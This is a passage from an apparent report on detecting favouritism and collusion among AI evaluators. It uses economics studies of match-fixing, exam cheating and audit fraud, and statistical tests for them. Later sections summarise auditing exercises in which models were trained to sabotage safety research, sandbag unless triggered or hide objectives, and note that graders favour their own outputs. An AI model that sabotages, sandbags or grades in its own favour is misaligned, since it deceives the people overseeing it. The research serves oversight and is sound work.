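A wrestler who needs one more win might simply try harder. To test this, Duggan and Levitt looked at later matches between the same two men. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the win rate of the man who had needed the win and his rate in the pair's earlier meetings.

| Result of the match he needed | One or two meetings before | Next meeting | Meeting after that |
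|---|---|---|---|
| He won | +1.9 | −7.9 | +2.8 |
| He lost | −3.5 | −4.0 | −3.9 |

Wrestlers who had won the match they needed had a win rate about 10 percentage points lower at their next meeting with the same opponent than just before that match, and then returned to normal. Those who had lost showed no such drop. A returned favour would explain this pattern, while extra effort cannot easily do so. The returned wins amounted to only about two-thirds of the extra wins, which is little compensation for throwing a match, so Duggan and Levitt suspected that wrestlers also paid in cash, though they had no direct evidence of it.

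Several other patterns also point to fixing:

- The excess disappeared in three tournaments held while the press was covering allegations of match-fixing. The evidence is limited, because the difference from other tournaments was statistically significant in only two of three versions of the analysis.
- It also disappeared when the opponent was in contention for a tournament prize and so had more to lose. That opponent would have been trying harder too, so this result fits both explanations.
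- Some pairs of stables, the groups in which wrestlers live and train, seemed to have an arrangement. If wrestlers from either stable had often won the matches they needed against the other, the next one to need a win was also more likely to get it.
- Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as clean. When two of the "corrupt" wrestlers met and one needed the win, he won 26 percentage points more often than usual. Matches involving a "clean" wrestler showed no significant excess.

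Not every prediction held up. Promises of future favours should be more credible between wrestlers who meet often, but such pairs showed no larger excess. Wrestlers near retirement, who have less time to return a favour, did only slightly worse in the matches they needed to win, and the difference could be due to chance.

### The 2011 phone messages

Sumo's governing body kept denying that wrestlers fixed matches. In early 2011, police investigating illegal betting found dozens of text messages suggesting that wrestlers had sold bouts for thousands of pounds each, according to The Independent's *Thrown open*. RNZ (2011) reported that at least 14 wrestlers were accused, that three had admitted fixing fights and trading wins, and that officials had cancelled the spring tournament, the first cancellation in over half a century. The governing body eventually sanctioned 23 people.

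The messages proved that some wrestlers fixed matches, but not that any particular bout in the 1990s was fixed. Hori and Iwamoto, in *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*, reran the analysis with results up to July 2012. They found the same pattern in the original period. It was generally less than half as strong from 2000 to January 2011, and they could not detect it after the scandal. However, the period after the scandal covers little more than a year of matches, and Hori and Iwamoto acknowledge that wrestlers may have switched to methods that are harder to detect. The wrestlers whom officials punished had, on average, shown the pattern more strongly than the rest.

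They also examined trainees, for whom the fourth win matters as much as the eighth does for senior wrestlers. Trainees' results matched chance almost perfectly. Most of their bouts are between men with identical records, so both need the win equally. They also have little money to buy a win and are unlikely to meet the same opponent at the next tournament. Even when only one of the two needed the win, he won no more often than usual, which counts against the idea that effort explains the seniors' results. A valuable threshold therefore produces deals only when one side is willing to sell and the other can offer money or a returned favour.

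### Unlikely answers in Chicago schools

A grader can tamper with results without a partner. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt examined multiple-choice tests taken by Chicago pupils between 1993 and 2000. From 1996, low scores could put a school on probation or make a pupil repeat a year, so some teachers had a reason to correct their pupils' answer sheets.

Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of this. One was a large gain in a class's scores that vanished the next year, since correcting an answer sheet teaches nobody anything. They measured it as

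swing = *g*² + (1 − *h*)²

where *g* is the class's percentile rank for its gain this year and *h* is the same pupils' rank for their gain next year. A class in the middle both times scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. A class at the 95th percentile this year and the 10th next year scores 0.95² + 0.90² = 1.71, close to the maximum of 2.

The other sign was an unlikely set of answers. A teacher in a hurry might correct the answers to the same run of questions for half the class, leaving a block of identical answers. Jacob and Levitt estimated how likely each pupil was to give each answer, then searched for the block least likely to have arisen by chance. They also measured how similar the pupils' answers were overall, and checked whether the similarity was concentrated in a few questions and whether pupils missed easy questions while getting hard ones right.

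Either sign can appear in an honest class. A good teacher may produce a large gain, and pupils who learned the same material may give similar answers. In most classes the two signs were almost unrelated, but classes with the strangest answers were far more likely to have extreme score swings as well. In an invented example, 5% of ordinary classes have extreme swings, so about 50 of 1,000 classes with very strange answers would be expected to have them. If 150 do, teachers probably cheated in about 100. Jacob and Levitt used this kind of reasoning to estimate that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year.

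The method mostly caught blatant cheating. When Jacob and Levitt tested it by altering real answer sheets, it caught only 4% of classes in which they had corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the pupils. It caught more than half of the classes in which they had corrected six answers for half of the pupils, and it wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated good teachers who achieved the same improvement.

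In 2002 Chicago's school district let Jacob and Levitt choose classes for a supervised retest a few weeks after the official test. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports the results for 117 classes, 76 of them suspected of cheating. The table shows reading gains since the previous year, on a scale where a typical pupil gains about 15 points a year. The last row combines reading and mathematics.

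| Type of class | Gain on the official test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Strange answers and a large gain | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Strange answers without a large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain with ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The most suspicious classes lost 16.2 points on the retest, whereas classes chosen at random lost 2.3 and those with large gains but ordinary answers lost nothing. Pupils may have made less effort because the retest didn't count, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference between classes. The district opened investigations into 29 classrooms.

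An auditor could look for similar signs in item-level records of AI evaluations. One sign would be an evaluator reporting a sharp improvement in a developer's model that disappears when someone else tests the same version. Another would be the evaluator passing responses that everyone else considers dangerous but failing milder ones. A different test set-up could explain the first sign, and rushed work could explain the second, but innocent explanations become less likely if both keep appearing in the same reports.

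### Scores just above the pass mark in New York

New York's Regents exams, which pupils must pass to graduate from high school, include essays and other open-ended questions. Until 2012, teachers at the pupil's own school marked them. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues analysed 1.6 million exams from 2004 to 2010 and found far too few scores just below the pass marks of 55 and 65, and too many at or just above them.

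*Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* (Andrews, 2016) reports that pupils were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history. Such ratios can mislead, because one extra mark for an essay usually raised the final score by about four points and some scores were impossible on some exams. Dee and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth curve to the number of exams at each score, leaving out the scores near the pass marks, and used the curve to predict how many exams should have received those scores.

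Suppose the curve predicts 1,000 exams just below the pass mark, but there are only 560. If there are also about 440 more exams than predicted at or just above the mark, graders probably raised the scores of about 440 exams. In the real data, the shortage and the surplus were also similar in size. Dee and colleagues estimated that teachers had inflated about 44% of the scores near the pass marks, or about 6% of all exams.

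The state had required schools to re-mark mathematics and science exams that fell just short of 65. This raises the pass rate even if every grader is honest, because a second marking can turn a fail into a pass but nobody re-marks the exams that passed. When the state banned the practice for all subjects in 2011, manipulation fell by about 80%. The rest disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the marking. A developer that asks an evaluator to double-check only the alarming results would create the same kind of bias.

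Nobody appears to have paid the teachers. School accountability rules and performance pay did not explain the pattern, and Dee and colleagues concluded that an important motive was to spare pupils the consequences of failing. AI evaluators who know and like a developer's staff could do the same for the developer without any deal.

### Testing for clustering near a danger threshold

In an invented record, 40 results lie within a few points of a danger threshold, and 28 of them fall just below it, where the developer avoids extra safeguards. If results were equally likely to fall on either side, the expected number below would be 20, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.2. A split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 would then occur about 2% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.02).

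But an even split may be the wrong expectation. If most models score far below the threshold, results become rarer as scores rise, so more will fall just below almost any cutoff than just above it. The auditor should estimate the expected split from results further from the threshold, as in New York. If a fitted curve implies that 60% of the 40 results should fall below the threshold, the expected number is 24, and *p* rises to about 0.26.

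The spacing of possible scores matters too. A test with 20 tasks can give 45% or 50% but nothing in between. If the auditor counted only results within three points of a 50% threshold, none would fall below it, because 50% is the only possible score in that range.

Even with the right expectation, scores can cluster just below a threshold without anyone tampering with them. For example, a developer might measure 47% and then set its threshold at 50%. The auditor should therefore record when each threshold became public and exclude any that developers set after seeing the results.

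Repeated testing has a similar effect. When a model crosses a threshold, its developer may add safeguards and test again until the remaining risk is acceptable, so the final results tend to land just on the safe side of the threshold. Dee and colleagues avoided a problem like this by using only each pupil's first attempt at an exam. An auditor can do the same if the record includes every test.

Stopping early can produce clustering on either side of a threshold. An evaluator who keeps improving a model's tools may stop at 48%, because going further could trigger a costly delay. Another may stop at 51%, because crossing the threshold has settled the question. Random variation between runs makes this worse. Suppose a model's true score is exactly at the threshold, and an evaluator reruns the test whenever the first result is above it, then reports only the last run. In that case, 75% of the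 reported results will fall below the threshold, even if every run is graded honestly.

If the evaluator fixes the number of runs and the computing budget in advance, these explanations become much less likely. The auditor can also compare connected and unconnected evaluators at the same thresholds, since a sloping curve or uneven spacing should affect both groups alike. Another useful check is to look at scores that have no consequences. In New York, the clustering at 55 shrank as that mark became less important for graduation.

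If the expected split is even and the true split is 60–40, the test will miss the difference about four times in five with only 40 results. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 200 results close to a threshold, which probably means pooling results from many models and several kinds of risk.

### Vote trading in figure skating

Evaluators can also repay favours through their verdicts. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, five judges allegedly agreed in advance to rank a Russian pair first. As Zitzewitz recounts, the French judge at first indicated that her national federation had pressured her to vote for the Russians in exchange for a vote for a French couple in ice dancing. She later withdrew this account.

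Trades like this would explain why, before 2002, only 25–30% of a skater's gain from having a compatriot on the panel came from that judge's own scores, and the rest came from the other judges.

Comparing the compatriot with the rest of the panel therefore understates the harm. Let *J* be the number of judges, *d* the compatriot's bonus and *o* the bonus from each of the others. Then

measured gap = *d* − *o*

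rise in the panel's average = [*d* + (*J* − 1)*o*] / *J*

The table adds two cases to the earlier invented example of a panel of eight.

| Behaviour of the other seven judges | *d* | *o* | Measured gap | Rise in the panel's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They mark honestly | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.375 |
| They trade votes | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| They offset the compatriot's bias | 3 | −0.4 | 3.4 | 0.025 |

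The measured gap is smallest when the skater gains most. An auditor who saw the gap of 2 and assumed the other judges were honest would estimate that the average rose by 2/8 = 0.25, a fifth of the true rise.

Ski jumping judges once did the opposite of trading votes. When a jumper had a compatriot on the panel, the other judges lowered their marks to compensate for that judge's bias. Judge selection may be one reason the sports differed, since Zitzewitz found that national skating federations tended to pick judges with the largest past biases, while ski jumping's central body picked those with the smallest. The compensation may not have lasted. *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, by Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, found that ski jumping judges still favoured compatriots from 2010/11 to 2016/17, but that the other judges' marks did not change significantly when a jumper had a compatriot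 on the panel.

For AI evaluators, too, a small gap between a connected evaluator and its peers could mean that the peers are returning favours. The auditor should check whether the peers rate a developer more generously when an evaluator connected to that developer joins the exercise.

### Finding hidden blocs

Vote trading may involve a whole group of judges. Zitzewitz tried every way of dividing the ten countries with the most skaters into two blocs, with some countries in neither. The best fit put Canada, Germany, Italy and the United States in one bloc, France, Poland, Russia and Ukraine in the other, and China and Japan in neither. These blocs resembled those alleged in the 2002 pairs event, even though he had excluded that event from the data.

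An auditor who doesn't know which evaluators might be cooperating can start by comparing all the evaluators' residuals on each item. If two evaluators tend to be too generous on the same items and too harsh on the same items, their residuals will be positively correlated.

Independent evaluators' residuals do not necessarily have a correlation of zero, however. Suppose *J* evaluators score every item, their errors are independent with variance σ², and the yardstick is their average. Each residual is the evaluator's own error minus the average error. The residuals on an item must then add up to zero, so when one is high the others have to be lower. For any two evaluators,

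variance of each residual = σ²(1 − 1/*J*)

covariance = −σ²/*J*

correlation = −1/(*J* − 1)

The expected correlation between residuals is −0.25 with five independent evaluators and −0.5 with three. With two it is −1, because the two residuals are exact opposites. These values change if the residuals are measured from a different baseline.

| Yardstick for the pair being tested | Expected correlation | With five evaluators |
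|---|---|---|
| Average of all evaluators | −1/(*J* − 1) | −0.25 |
| For each evaluator, the average of all the others | −1/(*J* − 1) | −0.25 |
| Average of the evaluators outside the pair | +1/(*J* − 1) | +0.25 |
| Exact answer key | 0 | 0 |

Leaving each evaluator's own score out of the yardstick changes the size of the residuals but not their correlation. Leaving out both members of the pair makes the expected correlation positive, because any error in the yardstick shifts both residuals in the same direction. If some evaluators are noisier than others, the formulas no longer hold exactly, but the auditor can simulate independent evaluators with the same noise levels to see what correlations they produce.

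Suppose that five evaluators score 100 items, residuals are measured from the average of all five, and A's and B's residuals have a correlation of 0.10. The correct expectation is −0.25 and the standard error is about 0.1, so the result is 0.35, or about three and a half standard errors, higher than expected. An auditor who expected zero would see nothing unusual, because 0.10 is only about one standard error above zero.

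A correlation does not prove a deal, because A and B may have used the same test suite or trained under the same people, and automated graders often share errors. To narrow down the cause, the auditor can recalculate the correlation separately for each developer's models. If A and B both add 6 points to the score of every model from developer X, their residuals will be correlated across the whole record but not among X's models alone, where the 6 points are constant. A correlation that persists within every developer's models instead suggests a shared method or a shared idea of what is dangerous.

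Ten evaluators form 45 pairs, and about two of those would look suspicious at the 0.05 level even if all ten were independent. It is better to pick the pairs in advance, for example those with a common funder, and test whether their correlations are higher than those of other pairs.

### Returned favours among AI evaluators

Evaluators who share a funder can be biased in the same direction without any agreement between them. If A and B both depend on donors who own shares in developer X, each may be generous to X for its own reasons. Their residuals on X's models would rise together, but neither evaluator would be returning a favour to the other. To find reciprocity, the auditor has to look at the order of events, as in sumo, where wrestlers returned a favour at their next meeting.

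Evaluators may have chances to repay each other when they review each other's reports, test methods or grant applications. If these reviews carry scores, the auditor can fit

A's score for B = A's leniency + quality of B's work + γ × (B's previous generosity to A) + error

where B's previous generosity is the score B last gave A minus the average score from other reviewers of the same work. A positive γ means that generous reviews tend to follow generous reviews. Friends, or people who share the same standards, would also produce a positive γ, but their generosity should be fairly steady. If A is generous only after B has been, and returns to normal once it has repaid the favour, a trade is more likely.

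The repayment may also come in a different field, as in the alleged Olympic deal between pairs skating and ice dancing. Suppose developer X funds evaluator A and developer Y funds evaluator B. A could go easy on Y's model in a test of biological risks, and B could go easy on X's model in a test of hacking. Neither evaluator has a direct connection to the developer it favours, so the usual regression would put both favours in the unconnected group, making favouritism look smaller than it is.

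To catch such a trade, the auditor can add an indicator for cases where evaluator A judges evaluator B's funder and B judges A's. Zitzewitz ran a similar check on skating scores from 2003 to 2009. A compatriot on the skater's own panel raised the judged part of the score by 0.390 points, while each compatriot judging another discipline at the same event raised it by 0.094. An effect that small would be very hard to detect in the few AI evaluations published so far.

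## Back-checks, planted flaws and random assignment

Two AI evaluators seldom judge the same model with the same access, tools and time, so existing records may lack the comparisons an auditor needs. More reports may not help, because developers will still decide who tests what. An auditor with some authority over the process can create the evidence by having a second team repeat part of the work, hiding known defects for evaluators to find, or assigning evaluators by lottery.

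### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly audits of their emissions. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. No audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of anyone who filed a false report. But some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a full set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000.

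With the regulator's help, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them in 2009 and 2010:

- A lottery decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
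- Engineering colleges back-checked 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen. These auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles. The back-checks found that 59% did.

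The auditors' false readings clustered just below the limit, as exam scores in New York did just above the pass mark. Of the auditors' particle readings, 73% lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. The back-checks ruled out the possibility that the readings clustered because plants were keeping their emissions just within the law. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, perhaps because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a figure slightly below the limit than to measure.

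The table gives the approximate share of readings within the legal limit, for all pollutants together.

| System | Auditors' readings | Back-checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system, slightly more than the 15 points they found without restricting the comparison to the same firm. The result therefore can't be explained by more honest auditors being keener to join the new system, and incompetence alone can't explain why a firm would report violations at one plant and hide them at another.

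About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (standard error 0.10). Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator rarely closed or disconnected plants only slightly over the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The estimated reduction falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if extreme readings are capped, so its size is uncertain.

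### Which part of the reform worked?

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment measures only the package's effect. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings. A reputation for leniency would still attract clients if there were back-checks but no lottery.

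The bonus started a year after the rest of the new system. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Nothing similar happened under the old system. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. The lottery also reassigned auditors at the start of the second year, and auditors learned how accurate their earlier readings had been, so either change could have contributed to the jump.

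The evidence that back-checks work by themselves is weaker. Auditors under the old system reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a back-check. Higher income probably doesn't explain the main result, because a firm working under both systems had the same income whichever plant it was visiting.

An experiment with AI evaluators could separate two of these parts by using four groups of assignments:

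| Who chooses the evaluator? | No back-checks announced | Back-checks announced |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Lottery | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Comparing groups 3 and 4 with groups 1 and 2 gives the average effect of the lottery, and comparing groups 2 and 4 with groups 1 and 3 gives the average effect of the back-checks. To measure accuracy, the auditor has to back-check some work in all four groups, including the two that expect no checks. Estimating any extra effect from combining the lottery and the back-checks takes about four times as much data as estimating either average effect with the same precision.

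### An equivalent for red-teamers

A back-check on a red-teamer can take two forms. In the first, which takes less work, a second evaluator re-grades stored transcripts. This can expose a red-teamer who called dangerous answers harmless, but not one who barely searched, because untried attacks leave no transcripts. In the second, another team attacks the model afresh, which is necessary to detect poor searching.

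The second team needs the same model version, access and number of hours as the first, and it should not know what the first team reported. Developers often change models and safeguards between tests, so the auditor should arrange for a frozen copy before the first test begins. It also matters who does the back-checks. In Gujarat, engineering colleges did them, and because they were not eligible to audit the kind of plant they were checking, they had no future clients to please.

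A second team may find more failures because it is more skilled, so the auditor should again check whether the first team's shortfall is larger for connected developers than for unconnected ones.

If the auditor back-checks 20% of reports at random, the chance of checking at least one of an evaluator's *k* false reports is 1 − 0.8^*k*. That is 20% for one false report, 67% for five and 89% for ten. Most AI evaluators publish so few reports that a 20% rate may be too low.

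A lottery among qualified evaluators would stop developers from choosing friendly ones. Each specialty should have its own lottery, since a biologist assigned to test a model's hacking ability would find little. If developers choose the evaluators for half of the jobs and a lottery assigns the rest, the auditor can compare each evaluator's work under both systems, as Duflo and colleagues did.

The register of connections is still necessary under random assignment, because an evaluator drawn at random may still hope for a job at the developer. The effective sample size is also smaller than the number of grades, because 500 grades from one evaluator on one model all depend on a single random assignment.

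### How many planted flaws do evaluators find?

Even a careful back-check can miss the flaws that the first team missed. Planted flaws avoid this problem because the auditor already knows about them. For example, the auditor could train a model to behave badly in certain situations, weaken a safeguard, or put an error into a piece of research that changes its conclusion.

AI companies and research institutes have run exercises like this to test auditing methods. The results indicate roughly how many flaws evaluators miss even when they have no wish to favour a developer.

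Evaluators do best when nobody has tried to hide the flaw. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an Anthropic researcher five models. They had trained three of them to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide the sabotage. With help from an automated auditing agent, the researcher identified all three saboteurs and cleared the two harmless models within two hours. The agent's own scores and report exposed only one of the three. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found 7 of 10 behaviours implanted in test models.

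Concealed flaws are much harder to find. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which performed below their true ability on some tests unless the input contained a trigger. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two, and classified one of the five models correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. Taylor and colleagues give no general detection rate, because one team and five models are too few to estimate it.

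*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) probably describes the exercise most like the review of a developer's safety case. A researcher carried out ten AI safety projects honestly, then produced 12 versions containing 33 deliberate flaws. Each of the 25 human auditors had 90 minutes per project, access to its files and help from AI models. Auditors fully identified the planted flaws they faced 17% of the time, partly identified them 9% of the time and missed them 74% of the time. Claude Fable 5.1, working without human help and unable to run experiments, fully identified 32%. With so few projects, the gap between the model and the humans could be due to chance.

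Detection also depends on the tools and on how the flaw was planted. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours for *AuditBench* and had an automated investigator examine them. The investigator succeeded in 22% of attempts with the least helpful tool and 58% with the most helpful. Averaged over all the tools, it found 51% of behaviours planted by the method that was easiest to detect and 22% of the same behaviours planted by the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 game in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective.

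An honest evaluator may miss most planted flaws, so a low detection rate is weak evidence of bias until the auditor compares it with the same evaluator's rate for other developers.

### Comparing detection rates

Suppose an auditor prepares 40 flaws and randomly puts 20 into test cases from a developer connected to evaluator A and 20 into cases from unconnected developers. Evaluator A reports 6 of the flaws in the connected developer's cases and 14 of those in the others.

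The auditor can use *Fisher's exact test* to work out how often chance would produce such an uneven split. A found 20 of the 40 flaws in total. If the connection made no difference, those 20 would be a random half of the 40. The probability that exactly *k* of them came from unconnected developers would then be

P(*k*) = C(20, *k*) × C(20, 20 − *k*) / C(40, 20)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. This gives 1.09% for *k* = 14 and another 0.19% for all higher values, or 1.28% together. An equally uneven split in the other direction has the same probability, so *p* is about 0.026.

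The gap in detection rates is 40 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 68, so the auditor can be fairly confident that a gap exists but not about how large it is. With half as many flaws and the same rates (7 of 10 and 3 of 10), *p* would be about 0.18. Even with 20 flaws in each group, the test would miss a difference about four times in ten if the true rates were 70% and 30%.

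Randomly dividing the flaws is essential because they vary widely in difficulty. In Shenoy and colleagues' exercise, only two of the 33 flaws were fully identified by more than half of the auditors who faced them, and 16 were not even partly identified by anyone. If the connected developer's cases got more of the hard flaws, A would look biased. The auditor should also spread the flaws over many cases. If all 20 were in one model, a single bad week for A could affect every result, and the results would be closer to one observation than to 20.

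Some test cases must have no flaws, because an evaluator who reports a problem in every case will find every planted flaw. Shenoy and colleagues asked auditors how likely each project was to contain sabotage. If every estimate of at least 54% had counted as an alarm, the auditors would have flagged 51% of the sabotaged projects and 31% of the honest ones. In Taylor and colleagues' game, the second team initially suspected all three harmless models.

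False alarms also help to explain why A might report fewer planted flaws for the connected developer. If A raises fewer false alarms about that developer too, A is probably demanding stronger evidence before reporting a problem. If A raises just as many false alarms, A may be searching less well.

Test logs can provide more direct evidence. If A's transcripts show the planted behaviour but the report omits it, the failure was in the reporting, not the search. The omission may still be innocent. The automated agent in Treutlein and colleagues' exercise usually flagged sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of them.

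### Planted flaws that evaluators recognise

An evaluator who can recognise planted cases can report those flaws conscientiously and remain lenient everywhere else, and the auditor would then find no favouritism. A clean result on planted flaws is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one.

Planted flaws can have side effects that reveal them. In Treutlein and colleagues' exercise, even the harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models. If the harmless models had behaved as well, all three saboteurs would have stood out. Taylor and colleagues guarded against this by training odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages, into some of the models, so that signs of retraining did not prove that a model had a flaw.

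Planted test cases can also look artificial. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) introduced a "realism win rate" to measure how hard it is to tell automated audits from real use. The rate averaged 4.6%, and rose to 32.8% when the auditing agent had real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The same kind of material would probably make planted cases for human red-teamers more realistic.

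The connected developer could also leak the flaws. Usually only the developer can retrain its model or alter its safeguards, so it would know where the flaws were and could tell a friendly evaluator. The auditor could avoid this by using a model with public weights, but an evaluator might not believe that such a model came from the connected developer. As a compromise, the auditor could plant flaws in transcripts or research files that it passes on to the evaluator.

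Each planted flaw is useful only for a short time. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that organisers cannot repeat a game with human participants who have learned the answer. Shenoy and colleagues revealed the flaws after each audit, which suits an experiment, but an auditor who plans to reuse a flaw should keep it secret.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Planted flaws measure how well evaluators search, but not how many real flaws a model has. Two independent teams can help with that. Suppose the first finds 30 flaws, the second finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. The first team found 18 of the second team's 24, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all the flaws, the total must be 30/0.75 = 40. In general,

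estimated total = (flaws found by team 1 × flaws found by team 2) / flaws found by both

Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different flaws, so an estimated 4 remain. The estimate has a standard error of about 3, so there could easily be none left or nearly ten.

Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They tag the ones they catch, release them and see how many turn up in a second catch. According to *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018), the method has also been used to estimate the number of faults in large computer programs. It assumes that every member of the population is equally likely to be caught. With two inspectors, the auditor must also know which defects each found alone and which both found, according to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017). Red-team reports would therefore have to describe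 flaws in enough detail for the auditor to match them.

Two red teams are likely to violate the assumption, because both will find the easy flaws. Suppose the model has 17 easy flaws, which both teams always find, and 91 hard ones. The first team finds 13 of the hard flaws, and the second finds 7, including one that the first team also found. The totals are again 30 and 24, with 18 in common, and the formula again estimates 40 flaws. But the model has 108, so 72 remain undiscovered, not the 4 that the estimate implies.

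Something similar happened in Shenoy and colleagues' exercise, where one project contained six planted flaws. Four of its five auditors fully identified the same flaw, and none fully identified any of the others. The formula, applied to any two of those four auditors, estimates a total of 1 × 1/1 = 1 flaw, so the project would appear to have none left to find. Among red-teamers, the problem may be worst with crowd-workers, who, according to *Security practices in AI development* (2025), tend to test the "lowest hanging" vulnerabilities.

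Teams that look in different places cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If one team specialises in biology and finds 30 flaws, and the other specialises in hacking and finds 24, they might have only 6 in common, and the formula would give 120. The auditor can reduce both errors by applying the formula separately to each type of risk and level of difficulty, although it becomes unreliable when the teams find only a few of the same flaws. When teams have similar methods, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

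A newer approach estimates the chance that the next test will reveal a type of failure nobody has seen. The classic version, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of tests. If testers run 1,000 sessions and see five types of failure once each, the chance that the next session reveals a new type is about 0.5%. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an upper limit on this probability that remains valid however often testers check it and whenever they stop. Evaluators who used it could not make a model look safer just by choosing when to stop.

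The basic method requires test sessions that resemble real use, but red-teamers deliberately look for failures. Li and colleagues extend it to tests chosen in other ways, provided that the testers know how their selection differs from real use. The limit covers only how often new failures will occur, so it doesn't measure how much harm they will do. A 0.5% chance of a new failure could be tolerable for formatting mistakes but unacceptable for help with a weapon.

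### What a red-teamer's silence means

A red-teamer who reports no flaws may have tested a safe model or may not have been able to find anything. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for how much a clean result should change our minds. Let *q*₁ be the probability that one test reveals harm if the model is dangerous, and *q*₀ the probability if it is acceptably safe. After *n* independent clean tests, the odds that the model is dangerous should be multiplied by

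[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]^*n*

If a test has a 0.9 chance of revealing harm in a dangerous model (*q*₁) and a 0.1 chance in a safe one (*q*₀), a clean result cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth. If both chances are 0.9, a clean result leaves the odds unchanged. Running many tests does not necessarily help. In one of Kaur's examples, a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, and an acceptable model gives one to one prompt in 2,000. A clean result on 520 prompts then multiplies the odds by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence of safety.

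*q*₁ is usually unknown, but planted flaws provide an estimate. Evaluator A found 70% of them for unconnected developers and 30% for the connected one. Suppose a model has an even chance of containing a similar flaw, and A never raises false alarms. If A reports nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.3/1.3, or 23%, for an unconnected developer's model, but only to 0.7/1.7, or 41%, for the connected developer's model. Readers should therefore give less weight to A's clean reports on the connected developer, even if nobody knows why A finds fewer flaws there.

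The reason may be a lack of time. In Taylor and colleagues' game, the second team ran out of time before it could retrain one harmless model or test one of the underperforming models on the task that mattered. Later analysis suggests that with those checks it would have classified four of the five models correctly instead of two. In Shenoy and colleagues' exercise, combining two auditors' findings raised the average identification score from 22% to 34%, counting partial identifications as half.

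Before accusing A of favouritism, the auditor should check how many hours A spent on each developer's cases and what access A had. If A had two weeks for the unconnected developers' models and three days for the connected developer's, the comparison of 14 with 6 is weak evidence of favouritism. If the connected developer set the three-day limit, it may have weakened the evaluation without any bias on A's part.

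## Auditing automated graders for favouritism

An automated grader can favour the company that built it, even without the time pressure or job prospects that can influence a human evaluator. Two kinds of bias can arise without anyone asking for them. *Self-bias* is the extra score a grader gives its own answers, beyond what their quality and the grader's general leniency explain. *Family bias* is the extra score it gives other models in its family, usually those from the same developer.

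Automated graders favour their own text partly because it is familiar. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) argues that graders tend to mistake text they would probably have written themselves for good text, and *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that the better a model was at identifying its own text, the more strongly it preferred that text. A grader may also favour copies of itself because they share its beliefs. If it wrongly believes something is harmless, it will also approve when another copy acts on that belief.

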